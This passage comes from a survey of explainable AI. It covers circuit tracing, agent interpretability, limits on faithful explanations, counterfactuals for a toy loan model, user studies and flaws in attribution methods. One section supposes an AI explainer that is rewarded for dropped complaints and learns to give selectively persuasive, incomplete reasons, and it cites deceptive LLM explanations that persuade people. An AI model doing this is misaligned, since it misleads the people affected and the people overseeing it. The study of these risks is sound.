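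A similar problem affects whole circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a cross-layer transcoder on a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that in real language models, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

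Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give an example. When the prompt is the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produce a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapses into features at the first layer. The average path from input to output is 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a stage at which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. If the original model also has that stage, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's steps.

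An intervention can sometimes show which circuit is right when matching outputs can't. If the model went straight from Dallas to Austin and the Texas features were a by-product, replacing them with California features should not have changed the answer. The model answered "Sacramento" instead, which is good evidence that the two-step path is real, at least for that prompt.

Gauderis and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among explanations. They measure the length of an explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it, and they prefer the shortest explanation whose corrections stay below a chosen limit. If applied only to final outputs, this rule would favour the misleading shortcut in the logical model. To avoid that, they also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the model does, so length only decides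 among explanations that already match the model's steps.

### Behaviour spread over many tokens

The circuits for addition and for state capitals each end in a single token. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token. It remains difficult to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. A 300-token letter explaining a loan refusal would need 300 graphs, one for each token. At 55 nodes per graph, someone would have 16,500 nodes to
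 examine and would still have to work out what the graphs have in common.

AI agents make this harder, because they act, see the result and act again. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of possible actions and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

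A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, predicted these errors fairly well before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Pushing the internal state along a direction from the probe corrected 85% of the invented actions but broke 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held across the whole dataset, the change would correct about 574 actions and break about 98.

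This control is useful, but it doesn't explain why the model invents actions. The direction also lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it partly reflected the prompt's format.

Aghzal and colleagues found no small set of components responsible for the model's errors. The best combination of changes to attention and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of them. Disturbing single components could make the model produce garbled strings, but its natural errors were sensible names for things that did not exist, such as a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". Causing errors by disturbing a component therefore does not show that the component causes the natural ones.

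The usual experiments were also hard to set up. In the Dallas example, researchers can change one word and compare two otherwise identical prompts. For the agent, Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. This produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. In about half of valid steps, the model had already used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list. Existing autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that guided the errors, probably because autoencoders learn features that are common in their training text, which may include little agent activity.

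This evidence covers only one small model and one type of error, so it doesn't show that agents can't be explained. But it fits the wider limits that Barez and colleagues describe. An analysis may find one real path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and even a well-tested mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control, because other parts of the network may compensate when someone changes it. They regard these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Some researchers hope to overcome them by training models to report on their own internal states, though such reports need checking too.

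### A limit on complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that one barrier is fundamental. If the right answers to the questions an AI faces are complex, and the AI predicts them well, then no completely faithful explanation of it can be short. Their theorem can be written as

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2 log(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

The terms have these meanings, with logarithms to base 2 so that everything is in bits:

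- X and Y are a question and an answer to it, drawn from the situations in which the AI works, and E means the average over such pairs.
- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the AI gives to that answer. The quantity −log Q(Y|X) is the log-perplexity. It is 0 if the AI is certain of the answer, 1 if it gives the answer a probability of one half, and 10 if the probability is 1 in 1,024.
- ℓ(X) is the length of a completely faithful explanation for question X. "Completely faithful" means that a fixed program can use the explanation to compute the AI's probability for every possible answer, as precisely as anyone wishes.
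- C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the answer when given the question.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the question or the answer.

The proof uses data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation knows the AI's probabilities and can use them to encode the answer in about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that prints the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

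Suppose the shortest program for a typical answer is 10,000 bits and the AI's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs at least about 7,974 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is around 1,140 characters, or a long paragraph. If the AI were much worse, with a log-perplexity of 9,900 bits, the minimum would fall below 100 bits because there would be less success to explain.

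A language model's code and weights are always a complete explanation, but a very long one. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with seven billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits even at 8 bits per parameter. A person who read English day and night for a year would take in about 4 billion bits, so reading the weights would take about 14 years. The theorem doesn't rule out a shorter complete explanation. The minimum length depends on the complexity of the answers, and Suzuki and Wang concede there is little hope of computing that complexity in practice.

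They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. That is a sensible assumption for an account of everything a chatbot might say. But the theorem is a very weak constraint on explaining a single decision, because a program can always print an answer by containing it. The complexity of an answer therefore never exceeds its length by more than a constant, and the choice between "refuse" and "approve" takes only one bit.

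The definition of complete faithfulness is also weaker than it sounds. If the bank's network always gives the same result for the same application, the short statement "the network refuses this application" is completely faithful, because a program can use it to compute the probability of each answer, 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. But the applicant already knew she was refused. The theorem deals with behavioural faithfulness, while she is asking about the steps the network took, including what it did with her employment record.

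The minimum length of an explanation can rise when it has to cover many decisions. We can treat a million applications as one long question and the million correct decisions as its answer. If the shortest program that gets them all right is 700,000 bits long, and the network gets them all right with certainty, then an explanation of the whole network needs nearly 700,000 bits, or about 100,000 characters. If a simple rule gives the correct decisions, the minimum is tiny.

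Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem can also cover a network's internal values if they are counted as part of the output. A complete account of every number behind one refusal could then be long, even though the decision is a single word. But an engineer who asks which features link a short employment record to a low score wants only part of that account, and the theorem sets no minimum length for a partial explanation.

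## How can an explanation fit the person who asks?

An engineer can work with a graph of 55 features, but the applicant the bank refused probably can't. The right explanation for her depends partly on how people explain things to one another, which philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 of their publications for lessons that AI researchers had mostly overlooked.

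Miller found that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. People rarely want every cause of an event. They expect one or two, given in a conversation where the explainer takes into account what the listener already believes.

### A loan model with two factors

A toy model illustrates these findings. It gives an applicant a risk score of 60 if she has both a short job history and high debt, and 10 otherwise. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 50.

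| Short job history | High debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 10 | Approve |
| No | No | 10 | Approve |

Suppose our applicant has both high debt and a short job history. If she asks why the bank refused her but approved a colleague with equally high debt, the answer is her short job history, because the colleague must have a long one. If she compares herself with an approved friend whose job history is just as short, the answer is her debt. The answer changes with the foil, even though the model and her application stay the same.

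A contrastive answer can also be easier to give. Lipton argued, in work that *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises, that the explainer only has to find the difference between two cases and does not need to know every cause. Even if the bank's model had hundreds of inputs, the explanation could leave out any that were the same for the applicant and her colleague.

Psychologists have found that when people select causes, they prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones, recent causes to distant ones, deliberate actions to accidental ones, and abnormal features to normal ones (Weld and Bansal, 2018, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*). In the toy model, both of the applicant's factors are necessary, since removing either would have got her the loan. But if most applicants have high debt and few have short job histories, people will probably pick her job history as the reason,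 although the model treats the two factors alike.

This preference for selected causes can mislead people. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by Lombrozo that people preferred explanations with one cause to those that combined two, even when the combination was more probable. Here the combination is the exact reason the bank refused the applicant. "We refused you because of your debt" is simpler, but it would falsely suggest to the applicant that the bank refuses everyone with high debt.

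Miller also concludes that people find statistical explanations unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. A network trained on repayment records has learned only that people with both factors default more often, so the bank may be unable to give the applicant a cause.

### What each person needs to know

Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is never opaque in itself, only to a particular person who lacks the knowledge that their role requires. His example is also a loan-scoring system, and he sorts its users by the questions they ask:

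- Tellers who enter the data ask what the system does. A teller has to know, for instance, that a date of birth goes in with the year first.
- Loan officers, applicants and auditors ask why it does it, by which Zednik means which facts about the world its output reflects. An officer needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and an auditor needs to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the score.
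- Developers ask how the system gets from input to output, and where in the machine each step happens.

Zednik concludes that several of these people can get their answer without anyone looking inside the system. This is true of the toy model, where an auditor only has to run four cases. But a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible cases, and the number doubles with each further input. An auditor of a large network may therefore need a developer's account of how it works to find out why it refuses people.

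The toy model also shows how the same refusal calls for different explanations for different people. Counterfactuals serve the applicant best. Her score would have been 10 with lower debt or with a longer job history, and she needs to hear both. If the bank mentions only her job history, she may wait a year for a loan that she could have had next month by paying off some debt.

The loan officer needs the rule itself so he can see that the refusal depends on two records and would be reversed if either were wrong. He can also see that the score is 60 whether the applicant's debt is slightly or far over the threshold, so he has reason to check the amount before following the score.

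An auditor needs all four rows, but the refusal and its two counterfactuals show only three. A model that also refused applicants with neither factor would give this applicant the same result and the same counterfactuals. The auditor also needs to know which applicants fall in the first row. If 30% of applicants under 30 have both factors but only 5% of older applicants do, the bank refuses the younger group six times as often, even though the rule doesn't use age.

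### Searching for a counterfactual

With two yes-or-no factors, anyone can try every change by hand. But real applications contain numbers, so a program has to search. Suppose that "short" means less than two years and "high" means more than €20,000, and that the applicant has been in her job for one year and owes €26,000. A common method looks for the altered application that minimises this quantity:

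λ × (points above 50)² + distance from the original application

The first part penalises a score that would still lead to refusal, and the second keeps the changes small. To measure distance, the program can divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that item, say five years for job history and €10,000 for debt, and add up the results. Without the division, the answer would depend on whether the bank records debt in euros or in thousands of euros.

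Waiting one year is then a distance of 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, and paying off €6,000 is a distance of 0.6. Leaving the application unchanged is a distance of 0, but the score stays 10 points too high, which adds a penalty of 100λ. If λ is 0.001, the penalty is only 0.1, so the search uselessly returns the original application. If λ is 0.01, the penalty is 1, and the search returns the one-year wait. The program must therefore raise λ until the result is an approval.

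In the toy model, the score jumps from 60 to 10, so small changes to the application don't show which way to search, and the program has to try many candidates. A neural network's score usually changes smoothly, so the search can work much like training, except that the program holds the weights fixed and adjusts the application.

The nearest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. This applicant can't make a year pass faster. If she has savings, she could pay off €6,000 this week, but the program treats that change as three times as far away. If the model used age, the nearest change might be an impossible one, such as becoming three years younger.

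Designers can reduce the problem by fixing the inputs that nobody can change and letting others move in only one direction. They can also measure distance by effort, though the effort of finding €6,000 varies greatly from person to person. Changes can interfere with one another. If the applicant takes a better-paid job to clear her debt sooner, her job history goes back to zero, and the program won't account for this unless someone has built in the link between changing jobs and job history.

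### Explanations that answer back

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and its designer can't predict which omission will matter to whom. Weld and Bansal propose letting people ask follow-up questions until they are satisfied that they understand. A user might name a different foil, request more detail about one group of people, or ask which training examples had the most influence. She might also edit the input and run the model again. A bank's loan applicant, for example, could remove a debt that the bank had counted but she had already paid.

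They illustrate this with an imagined dialogue about a network that tells dogs from fish. The network correctly labels a picture as a fish, but the explanation makes the user suspect that the network relied on the background. She asks for the training images that influenced the answer and sees that they contain sea anemones, but also that the system seems to recognise clownfish. She then removes the background and runs the network again to check whether the label changes. This last step is the most valuable because it tests the explanation instead of adding to it.

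Some working systems let the user adjust the level of detail. FRANK's explanation blankets do this by showing more or fewer steps of a calculation. Fanoos, which David Bayani and Stefan Mitsch introduced in 2020, describes when a learned system behaves in a certain way, and users can request a more or less abstract description. It uses formal verification to find the ranges of inputs that could produce the behaviour, then describes them in predefined terms. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated it on a network that balances a jointed pendulum and on a model of a computer's processor use.

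Other researchers want the person to be able to explain things to the machine as well. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), a person and a program exchange predictions with explanations. Each can ratify, refute or reject what the other sent, or revise their own prediction or explanation. A message counts as intelligible to its recipient if the recipient doesn't reject it, and the interaction has two-way intelligibility if this holds in both directions. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) applies the scheme to conversations with large language models (LLMs).

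This definition lets researchers measure intelligibility by counting labels, but the labels don't record who was right. Under the 2023 paper's definition, a system earns the highest grade, "ultra-strong" intelligibility, if the person never rejects its messages and it leads them to revise their view at least once. A loan officer who gave up a correct judgement because of a false explanation would help the system earn that grade.

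### Language models as explainers

Language models have made conversational explanation much easier to build. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. In Explingo (2024), one language model turns a table of feature attributions into a short narrative, and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. In a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, general users found such narratives more convincing than the bare attributions 93% of the time. They also understood the model's reasoning much better, though this did not affect how often they agreed with its decisions.

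A fluent explainer risks adapting to what persuades people. Suppose a bank rewards its explainer for each applicant who drops her complaint. If applicants tend to argue when they hear about their job history but give up when they hear about their debt, the program will learn to mention debt. Comparing its statements with the toy model's behaviour would reveal nothing wrong, because lower debt would have changed the decision. But the program would never tell anyone that a different job history would also have changed it.

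In 2018, Weld and Bansal asked whether an explanation should convince people or educate them. They cite Koehler's finding that merely offering people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

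### Do explanations help people decide?

Explanations can affect how much people trust a system, how accurate their decisions are, and whether they catch the system's errors, but researchers rarely check these effects. Suh and colleagues (2025), cited in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI (XAI) test their explanations on people.

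In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone, and that explanations did not solve the problem.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolates the effect of explanations better. This meta-analysis combines 33 studies in which people had to choose between options with a known right answer. People who had an AI system's prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had just the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of accuracy between people is about 10 percentage points, as it was in the loan experiment described below, adding an explanation to the prediction improves accuracy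 by roughly one point.

Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in the most careful studies, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could modestly help or harm. These studies also tested people who had to get an answer right, so they don't show whether a counterfactual helps a refused applicant get her next loan.

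#### Trust and the system's errors

A loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) suggests that an average gain near zero does not mean people ignore explanations. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces.

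| Explanations | Final accuracy | Agreed with AI | Switched when AI was right | Held firm when AI was wrong | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Chat with menus | 67% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Chat that also used the participant's own criteria | 64% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

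The fourth and fifth columns show average scores from 0 to 1 for cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI system. Explanations made people more willing to switch to the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly. People using the language model took almost three times as long as those given no explanations, and they nearly always abandoned a correct answer when the system disagreed.

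Explanations also made the system seem more understandable and predictable, but they did not significantly change how reliable people thought it was. He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but their tests showed no significant advantage over the dashboard. The language-model group was significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying which features mattered most to the system. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation overestimate how well they understand. This would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

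Final accuracy is a poor measure of what a loan officer contributes. A participant who accepted every piece of advice would have been right 70% of the time, more often than any group, and a bank doesn't need an officer for that. The officer's job is to notice the 30% of cases where the advice is wrong, and the scores for holding firm suggest that explanations made people worse at this.

Marusich and colleagues tested whether persuasive wording makes this worse. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied predictions, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not change significantly. People relied on the predictions significantly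 more with neutral explanations than with none, and reliance seemed to level off when the language became extreme. An exploratory analysis found that the increase came largely from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. So a plain, fluent explanation may be enough to cause over-reliance, even if it isn't manipulative.

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose over the stages. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the result is more useful alongside the larger studies than on its own.

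#### Conversation against fixed explanations

The strongest evidence for flexible explanations comes from people's opinions of them. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people who could discuss a fixed explanation with a chatbot called EMCEE came to rate the explanation as more useful and easier to use. Both ratings fell among people who only spent more time with the explanation.

Kruschel and colleagues measured performance instead. In a pilot study, 42 people predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a readable model. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, and it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw plots of how the model used each input. Some could also ask a language model about the plots, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

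The chat group correctly answered 50% of the questions about how the model worked, compared with 47% for the group with the fixed list. The chat group identified 34% of the regions where the model went wrong and the list group 31%, while guessing would have given 17%. The chat group's predictions were off by an average of 101 bikes, and the list group's by 98. None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result much, but with only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from conversation.

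Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 121 bikes. This is more encouraging than the loan experiment, but we can't credit the explanations, because both groups received them. Participants also knew from experience that people avoid cycling in strong wind, and during practice they saw the true number of rentals after each prediction.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. It compared each human–AI team with the better of the person and the system alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest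 that people need feedback to learn when an explanation goes with a reliable answer.

This idea is plausible but not yet established. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Marusich and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, but the explanations still did not improve accuracy, at least over 20 cases.

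Loan officers get much worse feedback than the participants in these experiments. A borrower may take years to default, and the bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank could make up for some of this by training officers to judge old applications from borrowers whose repayment records it has, including some that the network got wrong.

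## What makes an explanation hold up when it is challenged?

Practice on old applications might make loan officers better judges of new ones, but it would not help a refused applicant who suspects the bank has given her a false reason. Feature attributions are a good test of how explanations hold up in such a dispute, because they are among the most widely used explanations and researchers have spent a decade looking for their faults.

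The toy loan model is small enough to check an attribution by hand. Our applicant scores 60 because she has both a short job history and high debt. Anyone with only one of these factors, or neither, scores 10. An attribution has to divide the credit for her score between the two factors.

### LIME: a simple formula around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works with any model that someone can query. It makes altered copies of a case by removing some of the features at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for a simple formula g that comes close to the model f, by minimising

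Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for example by limiting how many features the formula may use. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

For our applicant there are only four possible copies: one with both factors, two with one factor, and one with neither. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is

score ≈ −2.5 + 25 (if short job history) + 25 (if high debt)

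This formula is off by 12.5 points in every case. It gives the applicant 47.5, which is below the cutoff of 50, so it implies an approval when it is supposed to explain her refusal. The coefficients also depend on how the weights fall with distance. If each change halves a copy's weight, both coefficients rise to about 33, and they approach 50 as the weights concentrate on the copies most like her.

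Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

A rough formula can still be useful to someone looking for faults. In an example from "Why Should I Trust You?", a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all in the atheism class. A developer can check such a clue, but the refused applicant has no way to do so.

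### Shapley values: the choice of reference

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It starts with a reference applicant, replaces her details one at a time with our applicant's, and records how far each change moves the score. The effect of a change can depend on the order in which the details are replaced, so SHAP averages each detail's effect over all possible orders. These averages are the Shapley values.

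A reference applicant with neither factor scores 10. If her job history changes first, the score stays at 10, and the change in debt then raises it to 60, so job history gets 0 points and debt gets 50. If debt changes first, debt gets 0 and job history gets 50. Each factor therefore averages 25 points across the two orders.

Now take a reference applicant who has high debt but a long job history. She also scores 10. Her debt is the same as our applicant's, so it contributes nothing, and job history gets all 50 points in either order.

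Both attributions are correct, so the choice of reference determines which reason is given. SHAP usually averages over a group of reference people, and the result still depends on the make-up of that group. If 60% of them have high debt only and 40% have neither factor, job history gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 points, and debt gets 10. A bank that wants to avoid discussing its debt threshold could report these figures without stating anything false.

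Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's score for every combination of features, which is impractical when there are many inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. The estimates therefore depend on the sample drawn as well as on the choice of reference.

### What an attribution implies about changes

An applicant who reads that debt accounts for 25 points of her score may expect paying it off to lower the score by 25. In the toy model, paying it off would lower the score by 50, and so would a longer job history. Shapley values cannot show both effects because they must add up to the 50-point gap between her score and the reference score.

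Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions of this kind can be useless for what-if questions. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the reference to the case.

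Even when a model has only one input, an attribution may not show whether reducing that input would raise or lower the score. Suppose two models use only the applicant's debt, and both give a score of 10 for no debt and 60 for €26,000. Measured against someone with no debt, any complete attribution method assigns 50 points to the €26,000 debt in both models. In the first model, the score rises steadily with debt, so paying off €3,000 lowers it to about 54. In the second, the score peaks at 70 when the debt is €20,000 and then falls, so the same payment raises it to 65.

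Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two behaviours near a case, such as a score that rises with debt and one that falls, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same attribution. If someone uses the attribution to decide which behaviour a model has, their worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and a reference group that lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.

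A worst-case proof doesn't show how real networks usually behave, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

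Their remedy is to skip the attribution and run the model on altered cases. Suppose the tester wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five randomly chosen runs would catch such a sensitivity at least 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs can act together, to roughly 20,000 for ten inputs by their estimate.

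### Why methods disagree

The toy model already gives an applicant several answers to choose from.

| Method and setting | Job history | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 25 | 25 |
| LIME, nearly all weight on the closest copies | Nearly 50 | Nearly 50 |
| Shapley values, reference with neither factor | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley values, reference with high debt | 50 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |

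The gradient is zero because the applicant is well past both thresholds, so a tiny change in either factor does nothing.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into conflicting explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for less than a tenth of the top 11 words. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when scoring whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a rank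 correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels.

Practitioners had few good ways to settle these conflicts. Of 14 who had faced the problem at work and described how they handled it, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear answer, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's prominent finding that 86% had no principled solution is based only on this small group.

The numbers in the table measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. But a number is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would let developers control the amount of disagreement. That may be convenient for developers, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that an explanation is right, just as two witnesses are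 less convincing if someone has coached them to tell the same story.

#### Retraining the model

Even one explanation method with fixed settings can give different results when a bank retrains its model on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 training runs that differ only in their random seed, SHAP may rank income first in about half and debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. An American lender has to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons could then depend on the seed.

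No ranking of strongly related features can be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining, and give a definite order for every pair of features. If two features have opposite orders of importance in equally good models, a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models, unless it treats the features as tied. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof of this result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

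The proposed fix is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% and reports ties where features are interchangeable. The average describes well what the bank's data and training procedure tend to produce. But only one model refused the applicant, and that model may have relied almost entirely on income. In that case, the average would be stable but still give her the wrong reason, so the bank would need to report both the average and the SHAP values for the model that refused her.

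### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

For images, attributions usually take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. In another test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

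Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything.

Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon disappeared. One cause is that the method multiplies a measure of sensitivity to each pixel by that pixel's difference from a reference image. If the reference is black, a black background gets a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the map of a white digit on black always looks like the digit. Someone judging such a map by eye could easily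 mistake it for a sensible explanation.

Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In tasks with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to it, including a version of SHAP. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be readable, and the classifier's maps varied a great deal once the weights were random.

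If an explanation method fails on a given task, that is strong evidence against using it for that task. Passing proves much less, because a method could respond to every weight in the network and still attribute the decision to the wrong pixels.

### When the explainer has something to lose

The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to understand their own models. But a bank that has refused a loan may have a reason to withhold a good explanation, because it might help the applicant overturn the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve what lawmakers want from them in such a conflict, because the bank can choose among too many plausible ones.

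The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant in the German credit data. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated with one kind of model also worked for another kind. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different for a patient on whom they agreed. In another example, changing the reference data moved nearly all the credit from one feature to another. A model's owner can also design it so that its attributions look innocent.

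Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason. They add that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly.

Their conclusion about true reasons is too broad. There is no unique way to divide 50 points between two factors that only count together, but it is still true that the toy model refuses our applicant because she has both factors, and that it would have approved her if either were missing. If the bank made a false statement of this kind, a test could refute it.

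The advice to test the model directly is sound and agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy. But most applicants can't query a bank's model, and the EU's highest court has since ruled that people in their position have a right to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. An explanation is therefore still necessary, and its claims must be specific enough that someone with access to the model could refute them if they were wrong.

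### Standards for a good explanation

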